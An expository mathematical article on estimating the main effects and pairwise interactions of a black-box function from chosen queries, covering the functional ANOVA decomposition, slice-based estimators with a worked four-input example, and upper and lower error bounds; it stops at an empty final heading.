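# Recovering the main effects and pairwise interactions of a black-box function from queries

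## Main effects, interactions and queries

A black-box function is one we can evaluate at any chosen input without seeing how it works inside. Examples include a trained neural network behind a programming interface and a long physics simulation. Recovering the function's main effects and pairwise interactions means working out, from its values alone, which part of the output each input produces by itself and which part comes from two inputs acting together. The subject draws on approximation theory, which studies how many values are needed to reconstruct a function, and on statistics, where the notions of main effect and interaction come from. It is useful for understanding trained models because we can plot a main effect as a curve and a pairwise interaction as a surface, but we can't plot a function of forty inputs.

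### Query access

Let f map each point x = (x1, …, xd) of the cube [-1,1]^d to a single number. Any bounded numerical inputs can be rescaled to fit this cube. A query is one evaluation of f at a chosen point, and the aim is to keep the number of queries low. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) treat trained networks and tree ensembles as black boxes, querying them point by point without access to their architecture. In a materials-science example from *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions* (Tyagi and Vybiral, 2019), x describes a material, f(x) is a property such as its thermal conductivity, and each query requires running a computationally demanding numerical solver.

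In this problem, the analyst can choose the points at which to query the function. Ordinary regression instead uses a sample drawn from an unknown distribution, usually with noise in the answers. In *Algorithms for Learning Sparse Additive Models with Interactions in High Dimensions*, Tyagi, Kyrillidis and colleagues (2018) query the function at any points they like and obtain much stronger guarantees than regression methods offered for the same kind of function. One advantage of choosing the points is that the analyst can vary one or two inputs while holding the others fixed, whereas a random sample in many dimensions almost never contains two points that differ in a single input.

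Any method that uses n queries consists of the n points and a rule that turns the n answers into an estimate of f. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, call this a sampling algorithm and judge it by its worst-case error, the largest error it makes on any function in a stated class. The points may be fixed in advance, or each may depend on the earlier answers. In the simplest setting the answers are exact, so repeating a query gives no new information.

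### Why a plain sum does not determine its parts

Suppose that f is a sum of a constant, functions of one input and functions of two inputs:

f(x) = c + Σ_i g_i(x_i) + Σ_{i<j} g_ij(x_i, x_j).

The running example has four inputs:

f(x) = x1² + x2x3 + (1 + x3)x4².

The function f can be divided into parts in more than one way. As written, it seems to have one part for input 1, one for the pair (2,3) and one for the pair (3,4). Adding 5x3 to the second part and subtracting it from the third changes them to x2x3 + 5x3 and (1 + x3)x4² − 5x3, but f keeps the same value at every point of the cube. Multiplying out the bracket instead makes x4² a separate part that depends only on input 4, and leaves x3x4² for the pair (3,4). Constants can also be moved between parts. No query can distinguish these versions, so more data would not help. A question such as "how large is the effect of input 3?" has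 no answer until we choose a rule for dividing f.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show how badly this can mislead a reader of a fitted model. Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The logical functions AND and OR look like two different kinds of interaction. Write ⊕ for the centred exclusive-or, which is 1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they agree. Then

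AND = 0.25 + 0.5(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5(x2 − 0.5) − 0.25⊕

OR = 0.75 + 0.5(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5(x2 − 0.5) + 0.25⊕.

The main effects are identical, and the interactions have the same size and opposite signs. Continuous inputs bring the same problem. The familiar model a + bx1 + cx2 + dx1x2 (where d is for the moment a coefficient) equals

(a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)x1 + (c + dα)x2 + d(x1 − α)(x2 − β)

for any numbers α and β. With b = c = d = 1 and α = β = −1, both one-input terms vanish and the whole dependence on the inputs sits in the product. One analyst would report two main effects and an interaction, another only an interaction, and their models would agree on every prediction.

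### The functional ANOVA decomposition

To make the decomposition unique, one usually requires each part to average to zero over each of its own inputs. The part for the pair (3,4) then cannot include a separate function of x3 alone, because that function would remain after averaging over x4. The result is called the functional ANOVA decomposition, after the analysis of variance in statistics.

Averages need a distribution. Let the inputs be independent and uniform on [-1,1]. For a set V of inputs, let P_V f be the average of f over every input outside V, which leaves a function of the inputs in V. With V empty, P_V f is the overall mean. The component for a set U of inputs is

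f_U = Σ_{V⊆U} (−1)^{|U|−|V|} P_V f,

where |U| counts the inputs in U. For a single input i this reads P_i f − P_∅ f: average out everything else, then subtract the mean. For a pair it reads

f_ij = P_ij f − P_i f − P_j f + P_∅ f.

The last term is needed because each of the two subtractions removes the overall mean. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) defines the same components recursively. The component for U is the average of f over the inputs outside U, minus the components of all smaller subsets of U.

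Each part averages to zero over each of its inputs. For example, averaging f_ij over x_j turns P_ij f into P_i f and P_j f into P_∅ f, so the four terms cancel in pairs. The parts are also unique. Suppose that some set of parts adds up to f and that each part averages to zero over each of its inputs. Averaging f over the inputs outside V removes every part that involves any of those inputs, so P_V f is the sum of the parts for V and its subsets. Solving these equations from the empty set upwards determines one part at a time and gives the alternating sum above.

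A main effect is the component of a single input, and a pure interaction is a two-input component that averages to zero over either input. In the example each square averages to 1/3 and each odd power to 0. The overall mean is therefore 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. For the pair (3,4) the four averages are

- P_34 f = 1/3 + (1 + x3)x4²
- P_3 f = 2/3 + x3/3
- P_4 f = 1/3 + x4²
- P_∅ f = 2/3

and the alternating sum gives x3x4² − x3/3, or x3(x4² − 1/3). The other components come out in the same way.

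| Component | Formula | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2/3 | none |
| Main effect of input 1 | x1² − 1/3 | 25.0% |
| Main effect of input 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Main effect of input 3 | x3/3 | 10.4% |
| Main effect of input 4 | x4² − 1/3 | 25.0% |
| Pure interaction of 2 and 3 | x2x3 | 31.3% |
| Pure interaction of 3 and 4 | x3(x4² − 1/3) | 8.3% |

The last column uses a result from Sobol′ (2001), *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*. It follows from the zero averages that the product of any two different components averages to zero, so the variances of the components add up to the variance of f, here 16/45. An analyst who discarded inputs without a main effect would lose input 2, whose main effect is exactly zero even though it takes part in the largest component. Sobol′ describes the same pattern for the amounts of two chemical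 elements, where a large interaction beside small main effects points to compounds that contain both.

Papers on queries use two other conventions. Tyagi and colleagues centre only as far as uniqueness requires. They define the degree of an input, ρ, as the number of pairs in which it interacts, and give an interacting input a separate one-input part only if its degree is above one. If its degree is one, its main effect is included in the part for its single pair. In the example, input 3 has degree two, so x3/3 remains a separate part. Input 4 has degree one, so its main effect is added to the interaction, and the part for (3,4) becomes (1 + x3)(x4² − 1/3). Such a part is called a pair component here, to distinguish it from a pure interaction.

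The second convention replaces averaging with substitution. Tyagi and Vybiral concentrate each input's distribution at zero, called the anchor, so P_V f is f with every input outside V set to zero. The alternating sum still applies, but the zero-average conditions become the condition that a component is zero whenever one of its inputs is zero. The example now has constant 0, one-input parts x1² and x4², and two-input parts x2x3 and x3x4². Input 3 no longer has a one-input part, since f is zero along the whole line on which only x3 varies. Both answers are correct, because "the effect of input 3" means something different when the other inputs range over the cube than when they are fixed at zero. Each value of the anchored P_V f takes one query, while a true average takes many, and estimation from lines and planes of queries uses this advantage.

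All this assumes that the inputs vary independently. If they do not, the alternating sum of conditional averages no longer isolates pure interactions, and the definition has to change.

The decomposition is much older than its use on trained models. Hoeffding's 1948 paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied the variance of U-statistics, which average a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample. The entry *Hoeffding decomposition* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics traces the name to that paper. *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 1990) proved a decomposition theorem for integrable functions and gave a Monte Carlo algorithm for measuring how strongly any group of inputs affects a function. The algorithm needs only values of the function, which brought the idea close to its present use.

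Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, estimated the components from random samples. If each component involves at most r inputs and has smoothness p, the error in the mean-square sense falls like n^(-p/(2p+r)) with n observations. The exponent depends on r rather than the total number of inputs. Hooker (2004), in *Discovering additive structure in black box functions*, applied the decomposition to learned prediction functions and scored each interaction by how much less accurately the function can be approximated without it.

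### Smoothness, error and the number of queries

Finitely many queries cannot determine an arbitrary function, because it could take any value at the points not queried. Recovering it requires an assumption, traditionally smoothness. A function is C^m smooth if all its partial derivatives up to order m exist and are continuous. The example function is a polynomial, so it is C^m smooth for every m. An error bound also requires a limit on the size of the derivatives, because a smooth function with large derivatives can still vary widely between neighbouring queried points.

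The sup-norm error of an estimate f̂ is the largest value of |f(x) − f̂(x)| anywhere in the cube. This is a strict standard, because an estimate that is excellent on average still has a large sup-norm error if it is far off in one corner. A bound on the sup-norm error also bounds the error in the components. Averaging never increases the largest gap, and a pure interaction combines four averages, so an estimate of f that is within δ everywhere yields every pure interaction to within 4δ.

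*Uniform recovery of high-dimensional C^r-functions* (Krieg, 2018) bounds the number of queries needed when smoothness is the only assumption. It considers functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose partial derivatives up to order m are at most one in absolute value. Guaranteeing a sup-norm error of δ for every such function takes on the order of δ^(-d/m) queries, even if each query point may depend on earlier answers.

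To see where the exponent comes from, suppose every query returns zero. If a nonzero function g in the class is zero at every queried point, then g and −g both fit the answers, and any estimate has an error of at least the maximum of |g| for one of them. Dividing the cube into cells of side h gives about h^(-d) cells, so with fewer queries than cells, at least one cell contains no query. A smooth bump inside that cell can reach a height proportional to h^m before its mth derivatives grow too large. For the height to fall below δ, h must shrink to about δ^(1/m), and the number of cells is then about δ^(-d/m). Krieg also shows that querying a regular grid, with a small cluster of extra points around each grid point, achieves this order by using a Taylor polynomial in each cell.

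For m = 3 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the formula gives about 5 queries for one input, 22 for two, 460 for four, 4.6 million for ten and 2 × 10^13 for twenty. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. The constants make this growth even faster. For even m, Krieg's bounds for small δ have the form (C√d δ^(-1/m))^d, where C depends only on m, so for a fixed error the count grows faster than exponentially in d.

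More smoothness raises m and lowers the exponent, but it does not remove the curse of dimensionality. For infinitely differentiable functions, Tyagi and Vybiral cite a lower bound of order 2^⌊d/2⌋ queries for any error below one, which is about 10^15 for a hundred inputs. Tight enough limits on the derivatives can avoid the curse. Krieg mentions a class of infinitely differentiable functions for which this happens, but it requires, among other things, that the largest first derivatives in all d directions add up to at most one. If there are many inputs, most of them can then have only very little influence, so the condition is as much an assumption about structure as about smoothness.

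The assumption here is that f has no components with three or more inputs. Whether this holds depends on f, not on how f is written, because if any sum of one- and two-input functions equals f, the alternating sum is exactly zero for every larger set of inputs. A full decomposition of a function with d inputs has 2^d components. For ten inputs, the assumption reduces the number from 1,024 to 56. Tyagi and colleagues also assume that f depends on only a few inputs, called active inputs, and that few pairs interact.

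Whether real functions look like this is an empirical question. Sobol′ credits the chemist Herschel Rabitz with suggesting that low-order interactions often dominate in mathematical models, and proves that dropping the higher-order components loses exactly their share of the variance. Sobol′'s numerical example is a product of eight one-input functions, two of which matter strongly, and components with three or more inputs hold only about 2% of its variance. By contrast, the mean, main effects and pairwise interactions of the function x1x2x3 are all zero, so a method that estimates only these would return zero even though the function reaches 1 at a corner of the cube.

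When the assumption holds, recovering the function takes far fewer queries. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, so at 22 queries per pair the same rough count gives about a thousand queries instead of 4.6 million, even if every pair interacts. To work with so few queries, an estimator has to estimate each two-input component separately, although every query returns only their sum.

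## Estimating each component from lines and planes of queries

If every input except x1 stays at zero, any change in the answer comes from components that contain x1. Tyagi and colleagues use this fact to estimate each component. They query f along a line or over a plane through the centre of the cube, holding every other input at its anchor, zero. A slice is the function restricted to such a line or plane. They fit a smooth curve or surface to the answers, then subtract averages of the fit until only the wanted component remains. The method requires a list of the active inputs and the interacting pairs, which must come from a separate search.

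### The form to recover

Write E_j[h] for the average of a function h over x_j, uniform on [-1,1], and E_jk[h] for its average over x_j and x_k together. Tyagi and colleagues write f as

f(x) = c + Σ_p φ_p(x_p) + Σ_(j,k) φ_jk(x_j, x_k) + Σ_q φ_q(x_q).

Here p runs over the active inputs that do not interact, (j,k) over the interacting pairs, and q over the inputs of degree above one. The constant c is the overall mean of f, and every φ has an overall mean of zero. The pair components also satisfy

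E_k[φ_jk] = 0 if ρ(j) > 1, and E_j[φ_jk] = 0 if ρ(k) > 1.

The indices look crossed because averaging over x_k leaves a function of x_j. If input j has degree above one, that function belongs in the separate component φ_j. If input j has degree one, x_j appears in only one pair component and has no separate φ_j, so the function stays in that pair component.

This form only regroups the functional ANOVA components, so it is unique too. For the running example f(x) = x1² + x2x3 + (1 + x3)x4², the estimator should return c = 2/3, φ_1 = x1² − 1/3, φ_23 = x2x3, φ_34 = (1 + x3)(x4² − 1/3) and φ_3 = x3/3.

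The conference version, *Learning Sparse Additive Models with Interactions in High Dimensions* (Tyagi, Kyrillidis and colleagues, 2016), has a different condition on the pair components: E_j[φ_jk] = 0 if ρ(j) = 1. That condition fails for a pair that shares no input with any other pair. If f were only (1 + x3)x4², its pair component would be (1 + x3)x4² − 1/3, which averages to x4² − 1/3 over x3 rather than zero. The longer paper corrects the condition and uses the same estimator.

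The appendix of the conference version also shows where φ_q comes from. Suppose that f is a sum of two-input parts g_qk and of parts that do not contain x_q. Then

φ_q = Σ_k (E_k[g_qk] − E_qk[g_qk]),

with k running over the partners of input q. In the example, x2x3 contributes nothing to φ_3, because it averages to zero over x2. The part (1 + x3)x4² contributes (1 + x3)/3 − 1/3 = x3/3. The analyst cannot apply this formula directly, since the parts g_qk are unknown. But it shows that φ_q collects contributions from every pair that contains input q, which is why estimating it takes a special set of queries.

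### From answers to a curve or surface

Queries along a line return values u(t_1), …, u(t_n) of a function u of one input. Tyagi and colleagues turn these values into a curve with a quasi-interpolant. A quasi-interpolant is a spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces) computed by applying a fixed linear rule to the values, without solving a system of equations.

A standard rule for evenly spaced points uses cubic B-splines, which are identical smooth bumps, one centred at each point. The curve is a weighted sum of the bumps, and the bump at t_i has the weight

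(−u(t_{i−1}) + 8u(t_i) − u(t_{i+1}))/6.

Each weight depends on three neighbouring answers, so a change in one answer alters the curve only nearby. Away from the ends of the interval, this rule exactly reproduces every polynomial of degree three or less. Near the ends, where a neighbour is missing, one-sided rules can do the same. On a plane, the analyst queries a grid of n1 by n1 points and applies the rule along one input and then along the other. The example's slices are all polynomials of low degree, so a rule of this kind recovers them exactly. For other smooth functions, it leaves an error that shrinks as a power of the number of queries.

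After the fit, the analyst has a formula for the whole slice and can integrate its polynomial pieces exactly. Every average in the estimator is an average of a fitted curve or surface, so computing it takes no further queries.

### An input without interactions

Take an active input p that belongs to no pair. The analyst queries f at n points where x_p takes the values −1 = t_1 < … < t_n = 1 and every other input is zero. The answers are

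f = φ_p(t_i) + C,

where C is the sum of c and all the other components at zero. Fitting a curve s to the answers gives an estimate of φ_p + C. Since φ_p averages to zero, the average of s estimates C, and

φ̂_p = s − E_p[s].

In the example, varying x1 gives t², which averages 1/3, so the estimate is x1² − 1/3, which is correct. The 1/3 subtracted here is specific to this line. It equals c plus the value of φ_34 at the anchor, 2/3 − 1/3, and is only half the overall mean of f.

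### An interacting pair

For a pair (j,k), the analyst queries the grid of n1² points in the plane of x_j and x_k, with all other inputs at zero. Several components still vary over this plane. If input j also interacts with input m, for example, then φ_jm(x_j, 0) changes with x_j. Collecting the terms by the inputs on which they depend gives

f = φ_jk(x_j, x_k) + u(x_j) + v(x_k) + C.

The function u is the sum of φ_j and the terms φ_jm(x_j, 0) for partners m other than k. The function v is the corresponding sum for input k. If input j has degree one, it has no other partner and no separate component, so u is zero. Likewise, v is zero if input k has degree one.

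Let s be the fitted surface. The averages to subtract depend on which of u and v can be present:

| Degree of j | Degree of k | Estimate of φ_jk |
|---|---|---|
| one | one | s − E_jk[s] |
| one | above one | s − E_j[s] |
| above one | one | s − E_k[s] |
| above one | above one | s − E_j[s] − E_k[s] + E_jk[s] |

We can check these formulas by assuming the fit is exact. If both degrees are one, s = φ_jk + C. The overall mean of φ_jk is zero, so subtracting the overall mean of s removes only C.

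If only input k has degree above one, s is φ_jk + v(x_k) + C. Averaging s over x_j makes φ_jk zero, because ρ(k) > 1, and leaves v(x_k) + C unchanged. Subtracting E_j[s] from s therefore leaves exactly φ_jk. If only input j has degree above one, the same argument applies with j and k exchanged.

If both degrees exceed one, s contains u and v as well as C. Its averages are

- E_j[s] = E_j[u] + v(x_k) + C
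- E_k[s] = u(x_j) + E_k[v] + C
- E_jk[s] = E_j[u] + E_k[v] + C.

The pair component φ_jk is absent from E_j[s], E_k[s] and E_jk[s] because its mean over either input is zero. Subtracting E_j[s] and E_k[s] from s gives φ_jk − E_j[u] − E_k[v] − C. This removes u and v, but it also subtracts their means, and it subtracts C twice although s contains it once. Adding E_jk[s], which equals E_j[u] + E_k[v] + C, leaves φ_jk.

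In the example's pairs, input 3 has degree two and inputs 2 and 4 have degree one, so the analyst subtracts the average over x4 or x2. On the plane of x3 and x4, the answers are (1 + x3)x4² and their average over x4 is (1 + x3)/3. Subtracting it gives (1 + x3)(x4² − 1/3), the correct pair component. On the plane of x2 and x3, the answers are x2x3 and their average over x2 is zero, so the estimate is x2x3.

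The last row of the table applies if we add the term x2(1 + x1)² to the example. Input 2 then interacts with inputs 1 and 3, and both inputs of the pair (2,3) have degree two. With x1 and x4 at zero, the plane of x2 and x3 now gives x2x3 + x2. The average over x2 is zero, the average over x3 is x2, and the overall mean is zero. Subtracting both one-input averages gives x2x3. Subtracting only the average over x2 would leave the term x2, which belongs to φ_2, in the pair component.

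**Splitting off the main effect of a degree-one input.** One more average separates this main effect from the pair component. If ρ(j) = 1, then φ_jk is the only component of f that contains x_j. Averaging f over every other input therefore gives c + E_k[φ_jk], and the main effect is

f_j = E_k[φ_jk].

If input k has degree above one, subtracting f_j from φ_jk leaves the pure interaction. If input k has degree one, like input j, the analyst also subtracts f_k = E_j[φ_jk].

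For the pair (3,4), averaging (1 + x3)(x4² − 1/3) over x3 gives x4² − 1/3, the main effect of input 4. The remainder, x3(x4² − 1/3), is the pure interaction. For the pair (2,3), averaging x2x3 over x3 gives zero, so input 2 has no main effect. An analyst who wants only pure interactions can skip the intermediate step and apply the formula for the case where both degrees are above one to every fitted surface, because it removes every function of a single input whatever the degrees are.

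### An input with several partners

Input 3 shows why an input of degree above one needs different treatment. Its main effect is x3/3, yet it appears to have no effect on the line where only x3 varies. When x4 is zero, as it is on that line, the pair component φ_34 contributes −(1 + x3)/3, so the sum of the two components is −1/3 for every x3.

The two planes that contain x3 do not determine its main effect either, because they give different estimates. Averaging the (3,4) slice over x4 and subtracting the slice's overall mean gives x3/3, while the same calculation on the (2,3) slice, averaging over x2, gives zero. Each calculation averages over one of the inputs that interact with x3 and leaves the other at the anchor. The (3,4) slice gives the correct main effect only because x2x3 happens to be zero at x2 = 0.

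Choosing another anchor changes the answer but doesn't correct it. If inputs 2 and 4 are both fixed at a, the line in x3 has slope a + a², which is 0 for a = 0, 3/4 for a = 1/2 and −1/4 for a = −1/2. The average of this slope over a from −1 to 1 is 1/3, which is the slope of the main effect.

Tyagi and colleagues use this kind of average. To estimate φ_q for an input q of degree above one, they vary x_q and give a single common value x to all the other interacting inputs. Inputs that do not interact stay at zero. Letting x_q and x each take n1 values requires n1² queries, as for a pair, however many other interacting inputs there are. The analyst fits a surface s(x_q, x), averages it over x, and subtracts the overall mean:

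φ̂_q = E_x[s] − E_(q,x)[s].

To prove that this works when the fit is exact, consider each kind of term in s and average it over x:

- φ_q(x_q) does not depend on x, so it stays unchanged.
- φ_k(x), for another input k of degree above one, averages to zero.
- φ_qk(x_q, x), for a partner k of input q, averages to zero because ρ(q) > 1.
- φ_jk(x, x), for a pair that does not contain q, averages to a number. This number need not be zero, because x_j and x_k now move together, but it does not depend on x_q.
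- c and the components of the inputs that stay at zero are constants.

So E_x[s] is φ_q(x_q) plus a constant K. Since φ_q averages to zero, the overall mean of s is K, and subtracting it from E_x[s] gives φ_q(x_q).

For input 3 in the example, the queried function is

f(0, x, x3, x) = x·x3 + (1 + x3)x².

Averaging over x gives (1 + x3)/3 and the overall mean is 1/3. The difference is x3/3, the correct main effect.

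A main effect is defined by averaging over all the other inputs independently, and a grid for that average would grow exponentially with their number. Giving all the other inputs a common value reduces this to an average over one variable. This works because each component that contains x_q contains at most one other input. That input still takes every value in [-1,1] equally often, and the component does not depend on the remaining inputs, so it doesn't matter that they move with it.

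The argument fails for a component of three inputs. Suppose f(x) = x1x2x3 and the list of pairs contains all three pairs. The true main effects are zero. But giving inputs 2 and 3 the common value x turns f into x1x², which averages to x1/3, so the method estimates the main effect of input 1 as x1/3. By symmetry, it estimates the other two as x2/3 and x3/3. All three planes give zero, so the estimate of f is (x1 + x2 + x3)/3. At the corner (1, 1, −1) this is 1/3, whereas f is −1. The error there is 4/3, the largest over the cube, whereas estimating f as zero everywhere would give a largest error of 1.

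The common value also relies on all the inputs having the same distribution. The functional ANOVA does not require this. In the appendix of the conference version, Tyagi and colleagues define the averages for any choice of distribution for each input. For lines and planes, the analyst can weight the averages of the fitted curve or surface by these distributions. For an input with several partners, one value x cannot represent inputs with different distributions, so the analyst can set them to a common quantile instead, for example to their medians at one point and their 90th percentiles at another. Averaging over the quantile then gives each input its own distribution, and the same proof holds.

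The analyst can also estimate φ_q without the extra n1² queries. On the line where only x_q varies, f equals φ_q(x_q) plus the terms φ_qk(x_q, 0) for all partners k, plus a constant. The planes already provide estimates of the pair components, so the analyst can subtract their values at x_k = 0 from f on the line, then subtract the mean. In the example, f is 0 on the line where only x3 varies. Subtracting φ_23(0, x3) = 0 and φ_34(x3, 0) = −(1 + x3)/3 gives (1 + x3)/3, and subtracting the mean gives x3/3. However, the errors of all the pair components containing input q accumulate in φ̂_q. Using the common value avoids this, but the surface to fit then includes every pair component of f at once, so it may vary more sharply than any single one.

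### The constant and the surrogate

The formulas of Tyagi and colleagues supply the components, and the constant c remains. Averaging f over random points would estimate it, but slowly. A single query at the anchor is enough. At that point f equals c plus all the components at zero, so

ĉ = f(0) − Σ_p φ̂_p(0) − Σ_(j,k) φ̂_jk(0, 0) − Σ_q φ̂_q(0).

In the example, f(0) = 0. The components φ_1 and φ_34 are each −1/3 at the anchor and the other two are zero, so ĉ = 0 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is the correct mean.

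Adding ĉ and the estimated components gives a surrogate, a formula that can stand in for the black box:

f̂(x) = 2/3 + (x1² − 1/3) + x2x3 + (1 + x3)(x4² − 1/3) + x3/3.

Multiplying this out gives x1² + x2x3 + (1 + x3)x4², the original function. When the fits are not exact, their errors add up. If each of the M estimated components is within δ of the truth everywhere, the estimate of c is within Mδ of the truth and the surrogate is within 2Mδ.

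With nine values per input, the example takes 9 queries for the line, 81 for each of the two planes, 81 for input 3 and one for the constant, or 253 in all. A full grid over the four inputs would take 6,561. The 253 queries would still be enough if f had a thousand inputs and only these four were active, because the inactive ones stay at zero.

Omitting an interacting pair from the list is worse than including a pair that does not interact. If the list includes a pair that does not interact, the derivations above still hold, since none of them requires the pure interaction to be nonzero. The analyst makes extra queries and obtains a pair component that contains no interaction. But if the list omits (3,4), the analyst treats input 4 as having no interactions and inputs 2 and 3 as an isolated pair. The surrogate is then x1² + x2x3 + x4², which lacks the term x3x4² and is wrong by as much as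 1.

Yet this faulty surrogate agrees with f at every point queried to build it, because x3 or x4 is zero at all of them. A good fit on the slices is therefore no evidence that the list is complete. Even with a complete list, a higher-order component can escape notice. The function

x1x2x3(x1 − x2)(x2 − x3)(x1 − x3)

is zero whenever one of its inputs is zero or two of them are equal. Adding it to a function in which inputs 1, 2 and 3 all interact with each other changes none of the estimator's queries. To test the surrogate, the analyst should compare it with f at fresh points where all the active inputs vary independently.

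## How fast the error falls when answers are exact

A fitted curve or surface usually differs a little from the true slice, and this difference carries over into the estimated component. The table gives the order of the sup-norm error when answers are exact and the analyst makes n queries per component. The error is at most a constant times the power shown.

| Component | What the analyst fits | C^m smooth | C³ smooth |
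|---|---|---|---|
| Input without interactions | a curve through n points | n^(-m) | n^(-3) |
| Interacting pair | a surface over a √n by √n grid | n^(-m/2) | n^(-3/2) |
| Main effect of an input of degree above one | a surface over a √n by √n grid | n^(-m/2) | n^(-3/2) |

Tyagi and colleagues prove the rates in the C³ column. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes ten times as many queries on a line and a hundred times as many on a plane.

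### Proof of the upper bound

Let u be the function on a line, with |u^(m)| ≤ B, and let h be the spacing between neighbouring query points. A quasi-interpolant Q turns the answers into a curve Qu. The proof uses three properties of Q, with constants K and Λ that do not depend on n:

- Q reproduces every polynomial of degree below m exactly.
- The value of Qu at x depends only on the answers at points within a distance Kh of x.
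- The size of Qu at x is at most Λ times the largest of those answers in absolute value.

Fix a point x and let T be the Taylor polynomial of u around x, of degree m − 1. Then QT = T, and T(x) = u(x). Since Q is linear,

Qu(x) − u(x) = Q(u − T)(x).

By Taylor's theorem, u and T differ by at most B(Kh)^m/m! at every point that affects the right-hand side. Therefore

|Qu(x) − u(x)| ≤ ΛB(Kh)^m/m!.

With n evenly spaced points on [-1,1], h is 2/(n − 1), so the error is of order n^(-m).

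The cubic rule from the previous section reproduces polynomials up to degree three, so the proof covers m up to 4. Away from the ends of the interval, K is 3 and Λ is at most 5/3, because the absolute values of the weights −1/6, 8/6 and −1/6 add up to 10/6.

On a plane, T becomes a Taylor polynomial in two variables and B bounds all partial derivatives of order m. The analyst applies the rule along each input in turn, which replaces Λ with Λ². The distances along the two inputs add up in the remainder, so the bound is Λ²B(2Kh)^m/m!. The exponent of h is the same as on a line, but n queries give only √n values per input, so the spacing is 2/(√n − 1) and the error is of order n^(-m/2).

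The third property rules out some natural methods, such as fitting a single polynomial through all n evenly spaced answers. This method reproduces polynomials exactly, but its Λ grows exponentially with n. In *Quantum Complexity of Parametric Integration*, Wiegand instead uses separate polynomials on small cells and proves that Λ stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of cells.

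### The sine as an example

The simplest rule joins neighbouring answers with straight lines. Its error is at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative between them, which gives a bound of h²π²/8 for sin(πx). The table compares this bound with the error of the cubic rule near the peaks of the sine, where the cubic rule needs no adjustment for the ends of the interval.

| Points | Spacing | Bound for straight lines | Error of the cubic rule |
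|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.0045 |
| 21 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.00029 |
| 41 | 0.05 | 0.0031 | 0.000018 |

Halving the spacing divides the first error by four and the second by about sixteen. The bound for straight lines is close to the actual error. With 11 points, the peak at x = 0.5 lies midway between two queries whose answers are both 0.951, so the error there is 0.049.

For the surface sin(πx_j)sin(πx_k), straight-line interpolation in both directions has an error of at most twice the one-input bound. The error is at most 0.099 with a grid of 121 queries and at most 0.025 with a grid of 441. Dividing this bound by four takes almost four times as many queries, whereas twice as many were enough for one input.

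### Centring the fit

Suppose the fitted curve or surface is s + z, where s is the true slice and |z| ≤ ε everywhere. Centring is linear and turns s into exactly the right component, so the error of the estimate is the centred version of z. Averaging z never increases its largest absolute value, so each term in a centring formula contributes at most ε to the error. The formula for a pair in which both inputs have degree above one has four terms, so its error is at most 4ε. Every other formula has two terms, so its error is at most 2ε. Centring therefore changes the constant in the error bound but not the power of n.

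The factor can come close to 4. This happens when z is ε at one point, −ε on nearly all of the row and column through that point, and ε on nearly all of the rest of the square. The four terms then each have size close to ε and add up to almost 4ε. But fitting errors often alternate in sign from cell to cell, which makes their averages much smaller than ε.

### No method has a better exponent

The upper bound applies to one kind of estimator. To show that no other kind does better for an input without interactions, we again place a bump where no query falls.

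Whatever n points the analyst chooses in the cube, their values of x_p divide [-1,1] into at most n + 1 intervals. At least one interval has length 2a or more, where a = 1/(n + 1). Let ψ be a fixed smooth bump that has height 1 and is zero outside (−1, 1), and let D be the largest absolute value of its mth derivative. Put a narrow copy at the centre x0 of the long interval:

g(x_p) = (B a^m/D) ψ((x_p − x0)/a).

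Each derivative of the narrow copy adds a factor of 1/a, so the factor a^m keeps |g^(m)| below B. As before, g and −g give the same answers, so for one of them the error is at least the peak of the main effect, which is g minus its mean. The bump covers at most a fraction a of [-1,1], so subtracting the mean lowers the peak by at most that fraction. The error is therefore at least (1 − a)Ba^m/D, which is of order n^(-m).

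Choosing each point based on earlier answers does not help. If every answer is zero, the analyst still queries a specific set of n points, and we can build g from that set.

The earlier argument about empty cells applies directly to a pair of inputs, and the hidden bump can have a height of order n^(-m/2). According to Wiegand's summary of known results, randomised and quantum algorithms cannot improve on this order either.

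On evenly spaced points, replacing the bump with a sine wave gives a sharper constant. The function 0.04 sin(5πx) is zero at all 11 points of the example, and the size of its second derivative never exceeds π², the same bound that holds for sin(πx). Therefore, if π² is the only known bound on the second derivative, no rule that uses these 11 answers can guarantee an error below 0.04. Joining the answers with straight lines guarantees an error of at most 0.049, so the best possible rule would lower that bound by less than a fifth.

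### Why some main effects cost as much as pairs

The analyst can never directly observe the main effect of an input of degree above one. Every answer also contains pair components, which disappear only after averaging over the partner input. So even though the main effect is a function of one input, an error of order n^(-m) does not automatically follow.

A version of the bump argument proves that this raises the number of queries needed. Suppose f contains an unknown function of x_q and x_k, and divide the square of these two inputs into at least 2n equal cells. At least half of the cells contain no query, so some column, covering a narrow range of x_q, is at least half empty. Put a bump of height proportional to n^(-m/2) in every empty cell of that column. All n answers stay the same, but at the centre of the column the average over x_k changes by a constant fraction of the bump height.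 Subtracting the overall mean makes little difference because the column is narrow. Adding a known interaction between x_q and a third input gives x_q degree two and leaves the argument unchanged.

Computing an average over some inputs as a function of the others is called parametric integration. Heinrich (2023), in *Randomized Complexity of Parametric Integration and the Role of Adaption II*, describes it as intermediate between integration and approximation, and credits a 1999 paper by Heinrich and Sindambiwe with settling the sup-norm case. For one input kept and one averaged out, Wiegand gives a best deterministic error of order n^(-m/2), the same as in the column argument.

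Randomly placed queries do slightly better, with a best expected error of order n^(-m/2 − 1/4) times the square root of log n. The extra 1/4 in the exponent comes roughly from averaging the remainder left by a fitted surface, which is of order n^(-m/2). If n further random queries are spread over √n values of x_q, each average uses √n queries, which reduces the typical error by a factor of n^(1/4). The actual algorithm repeats this on successively finer grids. For C³ components, the exponent improves from 3/2 to 7/4, which reduces the error by a factor of ten at 10,000 queries, before the constant and the logarithm. Random queries do not improve the order of the error for approximating the surface itself.

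### How smoothness enters the rates

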